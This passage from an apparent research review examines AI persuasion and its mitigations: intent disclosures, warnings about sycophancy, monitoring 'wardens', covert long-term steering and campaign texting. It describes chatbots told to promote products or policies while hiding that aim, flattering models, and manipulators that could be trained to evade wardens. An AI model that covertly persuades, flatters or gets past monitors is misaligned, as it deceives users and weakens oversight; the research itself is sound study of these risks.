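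The general warning may have worked partly because of when it appeared. Participants read it immediately before a conversation about politics, so many probably guessed that it applied to the chatbot they were about to use. If the same warning appeared above every conversation, including requests for recipes and spreadsheet help, users could no longer infer that from its timing. Some participants may also have reported less change because they did not want to seem easily led.

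### Where warnings have failed

Warnings have been less effective outside political debate. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people who often read e-books to choose one from a large catalogue, using either a search engine or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers had randomly picked a fifth of the books as "sponsored". The table shows how often participants chose a sponsored book and how accurately they could name the promoted books afterwards, with a score of zero for anyone who had noticed no bias.

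| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books ranked higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books listed first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

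The warning and labels lowered the share by 5.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Allowing for sampling error, the true reduction could be as large as 12.5 points. The chatbot's persuasion had raised the share by 38.8 points compared with the search engine, so even a 12.5-point reduction would undo only about a third of that increase.

One likely reason is that people had little cause to resist, since they had no opinion about the books to defend and a sponsored book was as likely to suit them as any other. But when they learned afterwards which books the chatbot had promoted, the share who kept their book instead of taking a dollar fell by about 5 percentage points. It fell just as much among people who had seen the warning and labels, so they had apparently not taken the sponsorship fully into account when choosing.

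Warnings also failed when the influence came through people's own writing. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2,582 people wrote about social questions with an assistant that suggested ways to complete their sentences. The suggestions favoured one side, and users' attitudes moved towards it more than those of people who read the same suggestions as ordinary text. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that they had warned people before and after the task and that "nothing helped". Warnings may fail here because people who have just written an argument themselves have no opponent to argue with.

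A third failure involves sycophancy, AI systems' tendency to flatter users and agree with them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a version of GPT-4o that treated whatever they had done as justified. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. Others saw a banner that also said this could harm their relationships and well-being.

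Both warnings made people trust the chatbot less and see it as less objective. Neither reliably changed how right people thought they were or how willing they were to apologise. The study could have missed a small benefit, since it can't rule out a reduction of up to 0.2 standard deviations in how right people thought they were. But people felt just as understood and cared for with or without the warnings, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may work through such feelings. People may also accept that flattery sways others but doubt that it sways them.

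This limit is serious because many assistants have no instruction to persuade anyone. If an assistant encourages the nurse to retrain because its training rewarded agreeable replies, a notice would have no hidden goal to reveal and no prompt to quote. A developer could only warn her about a tendency, as the banners did.

### What European law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of chatbots and similar systems to make sure people know they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious from the context. In the British experiment, an unusually prominent form of this disclosure did not reduce persuasion. That is no reason to repeal the requirement, since people may want to know what they are talking to for other reasons. Disclosure could also still reduce the influence of bots that pass for human, though it won't protect people from a chatbot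 they already recognise as one.

The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025, comes closer to requiring disclosure of intent. Political advertisements must carry a label and name their sponsor. If the sponsor used personal data to target an advertisement, recipients must also be able to learn the main criteria and the logic behind the targeting. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr say the regulation does not govern AI chatbots, but they recommend its approach as a model for rules that would.

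Their own experiment suggests that naming a sponsor may not be enough. Every participant, including those who saw no label, learned that the conversation came from a campaign promoting the policy. The chatbot still moved them by 12.6 points. The protection came from the fuller disclosure, which stated the chatbot's aim, its method and its instruction to hide the aim. People would learn more from the name of a well-known party or company than from the words "a campaign", but the experiment did not test such a name.

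Any such rule also depends on honest disclosure. A campaign that discloses its aim gives up about half of its influence and may also lose goodwill. People who saw the chatbot's instructions judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for the campaign. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked 1,800 people in each of the United States and Britain about possible contact from a campaign. Respondents rated openly persuasive contact as less acceptable and more damaging to trust than informational contact, and they rated AI contact as worse than human contact. A campaign therefore has good reason to describe its chatbot as a source of information.

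Hiding an aim can also reduce sales. The chatbot that concealed its promotion of sponsored books sold far fewer of them than the one that promoted them openly, but it still sold nearly twice as many as the search engine, and fewer people noticed the promotion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr conclude that intent disclosures should be binding and open to audit. An auditor would have to examine more than the model's instructions, because a company could also train a model to favour its products without any instructions in the prompt.

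### When warnings weaken good advice

Warning people about an AI's bias can also make them resist accurate corrections. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had GPT-4.1 correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that the model was biased against their political party. The strongest warning reduced the correction's effect by 28% (95% interval 16 to 40%) and lowered trust in AI. Among people who had firmly held the misconception, the share who abandoned it fell from 34% to 22%.

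These participants also wrote and argued more, much like the people who had read a persuasive chatbot's instructions. So arguing back doesn't show that people have become better at judging what they hear. A politician who dislikes an AI's accurate answers could make them less persuasive by calling the AI biased, whether or not it is.

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain et al., 2026) measured the benefit and harm of warnings in the same experiment. A second AI, the warden, read each conversation and privately advised the user when it suspected manipulation. The 120 participants made decisions such as which candidate to hire and which fund to invest in. An AI with a hidden goal achieved it 65.4% of the time without the warden and 30.4% of the time with it. But the warden also made people 8.6 percentage points less likely to make the right choice when the AI was honestly helping them. In the hiring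 task, for example, it too often mistook a discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for manipulation.

Whether a warden is worth having therefore depends on how common manipulation is. If p is the share of conversations with a manipulative AI, and all mistakes are equally bad, the warden does more good than harm when

p × 35.0 > (1 − p) × 8.6, so p > 8.6 ÷ 43.6 = 20%.

If fewer than one conversation in five involved manipulation, people would be better off without this warden. The real threshold could be lower, because manipulation may harm people more than hesitation does, and some of what was counted as harm was sensible caution. For example, when a coding assistant had a good reason to ask for access to a folder, users with a warden often offered it single files instead. Still, a warning that works well in an experiment full of manipulative AIs could work badly with an ordinary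 assistant, because manipulation would be rarer.

### Whether resistance can keep pace

Intent disclosure roughly halved GPT-5.6's influence, so current models have not outgrown it. But a notice that always removes the same share of an AI's influence can't stop that influence from growing. Starting from the British figures, and using the earlier estimate that growth in computing adds about 1.1 points a year:

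- If disclosure always removes half, a disclosed chatbot will move people by 12.6 points once an undisclosed one can move them by 25.2. That would take about eleven years.
- If disclosure always removes 6.8 points, the undisclosed chatbot only has to reach 19.4, which would take about six years.

Better post-training could shorten either period considerably. The British results slightly favour the view that disclosure removes a constant share of the persuasive effect, since it removed 7.6 points on the issues where people were easier to persuade and 6.2 on the others. However, this comparison is between issues, and none of these experiments tested the same warning against both weak and strong persuaders.

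The experiments probably also overstate how much disclosure helps users resist, because the chatbots had no information about it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's model could not detect which users had read its instructions. If the law required disclosure, a campaign would train its chatbot on people who had seen the notice. The chatbot might learn to admit its aim at once, praise the user's caution and offer sources, which could win back some trust.

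Repetition may weaken warnings too. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect people could get used to the notice, but everyone in their experiment saw it in only one conversation. Smith and colleagues interviewed 12 people about an early version of their labels for manipulative tactics. Participants rarely used a panel that listed everything the system had detected, and short tags under the messages worked better. In a real campaign, however, disclosure could protect people in a way the experiments missed, because someone who reads that a chatbot is meant to change her mind can close the window.

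Resistance would keep growing only if people or their tools kept improving. One option is to train people. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, built a game in which people play the role of a language model in training by predicting words, imitating sample answers and choosing the replies that a reward model prefers. Among 274 Americans, those who played the game had 42% lower odds of giving in to a persuasive AI than those who watched a video about the history of AI (95% interval 4 to 65%). If half of people would normally give in, about 37% would after playing.

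The players may also have become more discerning. Among those who agreed to pay, players gave more to a charity than the other group did ($72 versus $63) and less to a chatbot that asked for money without a cause ($43 versus $61). These averages come from small groups. The study also can't show how long the benefit lasts, because everyone encountered the persuasive AI soon after the game. A course would also need updating as the tactics changed.

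Wardens look more promising in this respect, because better models would make better wardens. Wachowiak and colleagues used an older, weaker model to watch the manipulative one, and it more than halved the manipulation. In simulated conversations between AIs, wardens much less capable than the manipulator lowered its success rate by 21 percentage points on average. A weaker model than the persuader's might therefore be enough to keep a user safe. But these manipulators had not been trained against a warden, and a company whose profits depended on getting past wardens would have a strong incentive to do that training.

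## From experimental effects to influence in everyday use

The people in nearly all of these experiments had agreed to talk to a chatbot, usually for money, about a subject that researchers had chosen. Outside an experiment, a persuader first has to get someone to have that conversation, and most attempts to do so fail.

### Receiving, engaging and accepting

The political scientist John Zaller argued in 1992 that persuasion takes two steps, because people have to receive a message before they can accept it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, apply this to AI and point out that most research measures only the second step. With chatbots it helps to divide the first step in two, since many people who see an invitation to chat will ignore it. Then

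average influence = share reached × share who engage × effect on those who engage.

Suppose a campaign invites a million adults to chat with its AI. If 60% see the invitation, 2% of those reply, and the AI wins over 10% of those who reply, the campaign gains 0.6 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.12% of the adults, or 1,200 people.

Doubling any of the three numbers doubles the result, so the argument that exposure matters more than persuasiveness depends on which number could grow the most. By the earlier estimate, a hundredfold increase in training compute would add only about 30% to a leading model's persuasive effect, whereas raising the reply rate from 2% to 10% would multiply the campaign's influence by five.

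Simon makes a version of this argument, as does *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026). AI may out-persuade champion debaters, but Hackenburg and colleagues showed this in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, and few strangers will give a campaign that much time. Tadepalli adds that people who volunteer for a study probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly. That point is weaker, since people often sign up for money before they know the topic.

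### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The most direct test of the gap between experiments and ordinary use comes from Kalla and colleagues (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks:

- a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against the person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally
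- an unmodified chatbot
- an unmodified chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. These effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

The size of the groups gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. If the three groups were equal, each had about 1,050 people. If people's earlier answers also explain half of the variation in their later ones, the 95% margin of error is

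1.96 × √(0.5 × (1 ÷ 1,050 + 1 ÷ 1,050)) = 0.06 standard deviations,

or about 3 percentage points on a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly. On these assumptions, the covert effect could be zero or nearly three times the estimate. The open conversation was clearly more persuasive either way.

The small average has two possible explanations. Perhaps the chatbot argued with most of its users and hardly moved them. Or perhaps it was quite persuasive but seldom had the opportunity, because people rarely ask a chatbot about one particular economic policy. If the topic came up with only some users, and the others did not change at all, the effect on those it did come up with was

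| Share of users with whom the policy came up | Effect on those users (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| All | 0.034 |
| Half | 0.07 |
| One in five | 0.17 |
| One in ten | 0.34 |

If it was one in ten, covert persuasion worked almost as well as the open conversation when it happened. The same chatbot could then have much more influence on subjects that users raise every week. But covert persuasion may also be weaker in itself, because a chatbot that hides its aim can't argue openly for ten minutes. Hiding the aim also reduced sales in the e-book experiment.

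Kalla and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. That conclusion follows for a policy like this one, whichever explanation is right, but it is less certain for other subjects or for a chatbot that raises the topic itself even though some users will notice. The comparison also somewhat favours the open conversation, which came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade.

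### Voters in three countries

Elections are a harder test of persuasion than most policy questions, since many voters have already made up their minds. In a 2025 *Nature* study by Lin and colleagues, more than 2,000 Americans talked to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to Smithsonian magazine, voters first explained their preferences in writing, which the chatbot received, and then talked to it for about six minutes. Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot moved almost 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Trump one moved a little over 2 points towards him.

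These shifts are smaller than the ten or so points in the *Levers* experiments, perhaps because Americans had already heard most of the arguments about Trump. When the researchers repeated the study before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, they found larger effects.

The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, notes that the pro-Harris chatbot's effect was about four times the average for political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. Everyone in the study had the conversation, so the comparison covers only the accept step. An advertisement that reaches more than four times as many people as a chatbot still shifts opinion more in total.

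### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen, Kalla and colleagues tried to include the cost of getting people's attention. They began with two survey experiments on 10,417 people, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were about as persuasive as videos, including real campaign advertisements. In the first experiment, about 5 percentage points of the effect remained five weeks later. The researchers used this figure for both methods and then estimated what each would cost in the real world:

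| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, with an invitation on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| The same, with $1 for taking part | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, with people recruited on the survey platform Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

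The chatbot looks cheaper, but this depends on the third column. The researchers asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of an advertisement's experimental effect would survive in the real world. Their answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The calculation uses the lowest answer, 1%, for advertisements and 100% for the chatbot.

For advertisements, the cost per persuaded voter is $0.05 ÷ (0.05 × share of the effect that survives), or $1 divided by that share. If 1% survives, the cost is $100, but at the median answer of 14% it is about $7, much less than for any of the chatbots. The chatbots are cheaper only if advertisements keep less than about 2% of their experimental effect. A chatbot should keep more of its effect, because someone who types replies is paying attention. But it probably wouldn't keep all of it, since the people the researchers recruited on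 Meta were less willing to engage than those on Prolific.

More persuasive models, such as those in the 2026 benchmark by Chen and colleagues, would make chatbots compare more favorably on cost, because a chatbot that is twice as persuasive costs half as much per persuaded voter.

However, better arguments don't make more people reply. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta invitation that offered a dollar, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the invitation to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. Prolific had only about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that recruited all of them and persuaded 5% would gain 5,500 votes. A month of YouTube advertisements could reach 42 million people and gain 21,000 votes if 1% of the effect remains, or 294,000 if 14% does.

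### AI texting in the 2026 midterms

Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, campaigns used AI agents to text voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes agents that answer voters' questions and sometimes try to change their minds, in thousands of conversations a day. Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat who calls himself "personally pretty against AI", was one of the candidates using them.

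Most voters did not reply. Tadepalli cites one campaign in which 1.7% of the targeted voters responded, and 10 to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, a firm that sells AI texting, says in WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* that 5 to 10% of people respond and that 10 to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. By July his firm had sent 2.5 million messages and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per hundred messages. That could be consistent with his 5 to 10% response rate if each person received several messages.

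Before Wisconsin's April 2026 Supreme Court election, a group supporting the liberal judge Chris Taylor used an AI assistant to text 1.1 million people. The headline of Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) suggests that around 1% or less replied. Taylor won easily, so we can't tell from the result whether the assistant helped.

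The companies hope better invitations will raise these rates. *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*, in Campaigns and Elections, describes Convos, a startup that wants to replace the usual block of text and link with an open-ended conversation about the voter's own questions. If that worked, it could matter more to campaigns than a new AI model.

Tadepalli also looks for AI persuasion in the election results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side. If the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence about chatbots, because the advertisements were not conversations and polling errors can have many causes.

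Tadepalli's evidence on covert foreign propaganda is more relevant. OpenAI's first report on such operations documented five that had used its models. None scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they spread, and many used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. These operations failed to find an audience that could accept or reject their arguments.

### A large effect on few people, or a small one on many

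The field experiment's two figures, 21 points and 1 point, allow a comparison between a campaign and an assistant. Suppose first that a campaign texts a million voters and gets the 1.7% response rate:

- voters who reply: 17,000
- voters who have a long conversation: 1,700 to 3,400
- voters whom the conversation wins over, at 21 percentage points: about 360 to 710

This estimate assumes that a long exchange of texts is as persuasive as the open conversation in the experiment and that shorter exchanges have no effect. If every reply led to a full conversation, the campaign would win over about 3,600 people. The estimate also assumes that the people who reply are typical, but they could easily be supporters who already agree or opponents who want to argue.

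Now suppose that a company covertly steers an assistant with 100 million users, and that the average effect is 1 percentage point:

100,000,000 × 0.01 = 1,000,000 people.

The number of users is realistic. *It's the Algorithm, Stupid*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the hundreds of millions of people who use tools like ChatGPT each week as a captive audience. The assistant wins over more people in total than the campaign mainly because it reaches a hundred times as many. It wins over 1% of the people it contacts, compared with between 0.04% and 0.36% for the campaign.

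The million depends on several other assumptions:

- The true effect is 1 point. With the margin of error estimated above, the answer could be anything from nobody to about four million.
- The subject comes up as often as it did in the experiment, and the assistant's users resemble the participants.
- The company can keep the steering secret. With 100 million users, a leaked instruction or one good audit could cost it more than it gained.
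- The company can move every user in the direction it wants. In the experiment, the chatbot argued against whatever each person already believed. A company that wants to promote one side has little to gain from users who already support it. If half of them do, the million becomes 500,000.

Changing a million answers about an economic policy also doesn't mean changing a million votes, because few people vote based on a single policy and the users of a large assistant live in many countries. Even so, a company willing to take the risk would not need a very persuasive assistant to influence a close election.

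### When users come to the assistant

Defenders of the growth argument can reply that campaigns are a poor model for assistants. A campaign pays to interrupt strangers, whereas people open an assistant every day, choose the subject and often trust the answer. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that voters are using AI tools as nonpartisan researchers. One voter torn about the Los Angeles mayoral primary asked Claude, which linked to voter guides, described the races and advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass.

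Such voters are a minority, but they outnumber those who answer campaign texts. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* describes a May 2026 survey of 1,892 people, in which 15% planned to seek political information from chatbots and 68% were likely to use news articles. Many more will see AI-written summaries when they search the web. Some of the 15% won't ask a chatbot, but even if only a third do, that would be three times the share who answered the campaign's texts.

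Trust may also help with the accept step, as may the reluctance to argue with an AI that Tomaino found.

The eight-week experiment partly tests this reply, because its participants had a chatbot to use throughout and the covert arguments still had little effect. Access to users is therefore not enough, since users also have to bring up the subject and the assistant then has to argue for a side. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models explicitly instructed to argue for a position moved people towards it, but that ordinary informational conversations had no detectable effect. The estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

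A company could supply the missing instruction. Futurism quotes David Rand, a researcher on the *Nature* study, telling reporters that AI companies could meaningfully change people's minds if they "put a thumb on the scale". The voter in Los Angeles would have had no easy way to tell whether a company had done this.

The reply is most convincing for personal decisions. The nurse may never mention tax policy to her assistant, but she will ask it about retraining. She might spend an hour on the question, return to it the next evening, and want a recommendation at the end. She has then already completed the receive and engage steps, so there is no reason to reduce an experimental effect to account for them. The effect of about 16 percentage points in Luettgau and colleagues' trial of personal advice is probably a better guide for her than the 1 point from the field experiment.

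That trial also paid its participants, and its chatbot had no hidden aim. A better test would repeat the eight-week design with decisions that people bring to an assistant themselves, such as which course to take or whether to move house. The researchers would need to record when each person in the steered and unsteered groups first raised such a decision, and compare only the people who raised one. This would measure how persuasive the assistant was once someone raised a decision, separately from how often people did so.

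## Whether the effects last and reach preferences

The argument that AI influence could grow also depends on persuasion having lasting effects and changing people's preferences. Researchers have tested the first claim much more directly than the second.

### Follow-ups after one to ten months

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) is the best-known evidence that the effects last. GPT-4 Turbo argued with 2,190 people about a conspiracy theory each of them believed, and their belief fell by about 20% on average, enough to take someone from 80% sure to 64% sure. The effect was still there two months later.

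In 2026, *Science* published a notice about this study, Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. According to the notice, the published analysis did not screen participants as the article described, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The researchers reported that their corrected results matched the originals in direction, significance and size, and *Science* was still evaluating them when it published the notice. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. The immediate drop in belief therefore seems reliable, but reproducing it would not by itself confirm that it lasts two months.

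Effects on policy opinions have faded faster. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants a month after the first *Levers* experiment, 36% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained from one set of conversations and 42% from another.

The longest follow-up comes from the contest between AI and expert humans. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations (median ten), Hackenburg and colleagues asked the listeners for their opinions again, and 2,782 answered. Among these people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers had not planned this follow-up, but people who had talked to an AI were as likely to answer as people who had talked to a human.

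Even the 1.9-point effect is long-lived by the standards of this field. *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* withdraws an earlier claim that effects of reading fact-checks during the 2020 US election were detectable after more than two weeks, leaving only the one-week result.

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months can't come only from participants telling researchers what they seem to want to hear. They also had reason to expect AI's effect to fade faster than the humans', because long, rapid messages leave listeners little chance to think of objections, and opinions that people adopt without much thought tend not to last. But AI kept about a seventh of its effect, while the humans kept about a twentieth of theirs. This is only weak evidence against the idea that AI persuades better than humans by overwhelming people,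 because the human figure is so imprecise.

### How fast the effects fade

An effect that fades steadily loses the same share of what remains every month. Its half-life is the time it takes to lose half. If AI's effect in the contest had faded steadily over ten months, then

half-life = 10 × log 2 ÷ log (12.9 ÷ 1.9) = 3.6 months,

and 83% of the effect would have remained after one month. The *Levers* experiments found only about half that much.

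Sampling error in the ten-month figure can't explain the gap. Steady decay would leave 71% of the initial effect after one month if the true effect remaining at ten months was 0.4 points, and 87% if it was 3.3 points. The gap also can't be explained by some listeners answering sooner than others. Even if all of them had answered after five months, steady decay would leave 68% after one month.

Persuasive effects may fade quickly at first and slowly afterwards. Suppose 39% of the effect, the midpoint of the two *Levers* figures, remains after one month and 15% remains after ten. Its half-life after the first month is then about 6.4 months. The table compares this pattern with steady decay.

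| Share of the effect left | After 1 month | After 2 months | After 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady decay, fitted to the contest | 83% | 68% | 15% |
| Steady decay, fitted to *Levers* | 39% | 15% | less than 0.01% |
| Fast, then slow | 39% | 35% | 15% |

A plausible reason for the third pattern is that people soon forget most of the facts that persuaded them, but some people still keep the conclusion.

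Alternatively, the studies may not be comparable. The contest used different models, issues and conversation lengths from the *Levers* experiments, so its effects may have faded more slowly from the start. The conspiracy study fits neither pattern, since its effect apparently hardly faded in two months. People who give up a conspiracy theory may seldom hear it defended again, whereas they keep hearing arguments about pensions and immigration in the news. To settle the question, researchers would need to follow up with the same participants after a week, a month, three months and ten months.

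### When fading matters

Fading matters less if the person acts soon after the conversation. If the nurse resigns a week later, it makes little difference that she would have changed her mind by spring. A campaign can likewise hold its conversations just before an election.

The donation study shows how hard it is to detect a lasting effect on behaviour. Right after the conversation, AI raised 14.7 pence more per listener than the professional canvassers. About four and a half months later, when listeners got a new £1 bonus to share with the charity, the difference was 1.4 pence (−2.2 to 5.0). If the original lead had followed the fast-then-slow pattern, 27% of it, or about 4 pence, would have remained. That is within the interval, so the effect on donations may have faded no faster than the effects on opinion.

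Repeated conversations might also offset the fading. Suppose someone has one persuasive conversation a month on the same subject, and each works as well as the first. If the effects fade quickly and then slowly, what remains of the earlier conversations would eventually add up to nearly four times the effect of a single one. For a first effect of 12.9 points, that is almost 50 points, which is hard to believe on a scale that stops at 100. Later conversations must therefore add less than the first, but nobody has measured how much less. Hackenburg and colleagues leave this question to future research.

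### A new belief or a new preference

Most of these experiments measured agreement with a policy statement. Like the nurse's rating of retraining, that agreement can shift because of a new belief or a new preference. For example, a model might persuade someone that raising the state pension age would save twice as much as she had thought, which changes a belief, or get her to care less about tired 66-year-olds, which changes a preference.

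Fact-filled replies succeeded in the *Levers* experiments, which suggests that the conversations mostly changed beliefs. But none of the eight prompts included an instruction to change what people value. Even moral reframing appeals to values the person already holds. The experiments therefore provide little evidence of how well a model could change values if instructed to.

A study could separate the two kinds of change by asking one more question. Recall the applicant for whom getting a place is worth 20, trying and failing is worth −10 and not applying is worth 0. She should apply if her chance of success, p, is high enough that

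p × 20 + (1 − p) × (−10) > 0, so p > 10 ÷ 30 = 33%.

If she comes to care less about the new career, so that a place is worth only 10 to her, she needs a chance of success of at least 10 ÷ 20 = 50%. The researcher should therefore ask her how likely she thinks success is and how likely it would have to be for her to apply.

| | Chance she expects | Chance she needs | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | 40% | 33% | apply |
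| After the assistant lowers her estimate | 30% | 33% | don't apply |
| After the assistant changes what she values | 40% | 50% | don't apply |

A difference between the treatment and control groups in the chance they need would suggest preference shaping but not prove it, because the assistant could have changed people's beliefs instead. For example, if the assistant had told the nurse that developers often work late, the job would be worth less to her even though she valued her evenings as much as before. Researchers could reduce this problem by describing the job in detail, with the same hours and pay for everyone, but they could never specify everything she might have new beliefs about.

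Another test is whether a changed value shows up in decisions that the conversation never touched. If the nurse has come to care more about regular hours, she should also choose differently between two nursing jobs. A further test is to correct the facts. When Costello and colleagues had models promote conspiracy theories, later corrections reversed the rise in belief, as one would hope for a belief that rests on false claims. If the nurse learned that the assistant's salary figures were wrong and lost interest in retraining, her interest had probably rested on those figures. If she stayed interested, the result would be harder to interpret, because people sometimes keep a belief after losing the evidence for it.

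### From opinions to actions

Researchers may not be able to avoid this problem by watching what people do. Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, but this inference can fail. In their petition studies, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation between effects on opinion and effects on signing.

The effects on support and on signing had different causes. In the first study, telling models to focus on information raised their effect on support for the petition to 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts. It did not raise their effect on signing, which was 12 percentage points with the information prompt and 13 with the others. Across the fifteen conditions, how much people said they had learned was strongly correlated with the effect on support (0.87) but not with the effect on signing (−0.15).

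The second study compared eight strategies for getting people to act. The information prompt raised signing the least, by 16.2 percentage points. Getting people to plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the model choose among all the strategies raised it by 23.7 points.

The two effects also occurred largely in different people. Support rose mostly among those who had not supported the petition before, while signing rose mostly among those who already supported it. Political scientists call the second effect mobilisation. The AI gets a person to act on what she already wants, without changing what she wants. An assistant could mobilise the nurse by helping her fill in the application form, without changing her estimate of the odds or how much she cares about her patients.

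Signing a petition takes little effort, however. People may need to change their minds before they do something harder, such as switching careers, so opinion might predict those decisions better than it predicted petition signing.

In the experiments where models promoted conspiracy theories, raising people's belief had little effect on the mock social media posts they wrote afterwards, whereas debunking changed the posts a great deal.

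### Which claims go beyond the data

These experiments directly support the claim that AI can change opinions about policies, belief in conspiracy theories and some cheap actions. Several claims about preference shaping are extrapolations from them:

- *An AI that moves opinion by 13 points has changed what people want.* The experiments did not measure wants separately from beliefs.
- *Larger or better-trained models will shape preferences more.* The gain of 1.59 points for ten times the computing power is a gain in agreement with policy statements. If it comes from supplying more relevant facts, it may have no counterpart in values.
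- *Shaped preferences will last as long as shifted opinions.* They could last longer, because there may be no forgotten fact or later correction to undo them.
- *Personalisation adds little to preference shaping.* This claim is reassuring, but it has the same weakness. The gain of less than half a point in the *Levers* experiments was also in agreement with policy statements.

### Personal advice and career plans

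Studies of personal advice bear more directly on what people want because the participants talk about their own lives. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, 77.7% of people reported following GPT-4o's advice when the model had personal information about them, and 73.6% when it did not. Fewer people reported following advice about careers (64.8%) than about health (73.0%), but more than 60% reported following advice even when acting on it would be costly or hard to reverse.

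People can follow advice without forming a new preference. Someone who asks how to sleep better and then puts her phone in another room is acting on a preference she already had. The trial also relied on self-reports. Those who received personal advice were no happier at the follow-up than those who had chatted about hobbies, so there is no sign that the advice served their existing preferences especially well either.

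*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that measured something closer to a preference, namely how committed young adults were to their career plans. Participants spent four days answering questions about their careers, either in conversation with GPT-4o or in a written survey with nearly the same questions. In the larger of two samples, which 224 Americans completed, those who talked to the AI ended up slightly less committed to their plans and slightly more doubtful, with standardised effects all below 0.1. After a month they were also exploring a wider range of careers.

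Nobody had told the AI to weaken anyone's plans. Nepal and colleagues examined all the conversations and found that when people hesitated, the AI often asked them again to decide, and that those it pressed most ended with the most doubt. They think this is the most likely explanation for the trial's result. But people who were already doubtful would have hesitated more, which would have given the AI more occasions to press them. The effect could also be good. If the nurse had settled on software for poor reasons, becoming less certain after four days of questions would have helped her.

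AI can also help people pursue goals without changing those goals. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026) reports a trial in which 517 people received help with career goals from a chatbot, from a written questionnaire on similar topics, or not at all. Two weeks later, the chatbot group had made more progress than the group without help, but not significantly more than the questionnaire group. The chatbot's clearest advantage over the questionnaire was that its users felt more accountable to someone. The researchers found no sign that the chatbot worked by leading people to goals that better suited their own interests and values.

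### Five days of advice from an AI

Most of these studies involved only one conversation, but people use assistants every day. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had 992 people talk to a model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. In one group, the model received a summary of a long survey about the participant; in another, it received summaries of the earlier conversations; and in a third, it received no personal information.

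In all three groups, people felt closer to the model with each session, found it more useful and competent, and became more willing to take its advice. Personalisation did not make closeness or usefulness grow faster. It even seemed to make people less willing to take advice at first, perhaps because a model that already knows personal details feels intrusive. But the group whose model remembered past conversations showed the same reluctance at first, before there were any to remember. The cause may instead be the instructions on how to personalise, which both of these groups' models had from the start.

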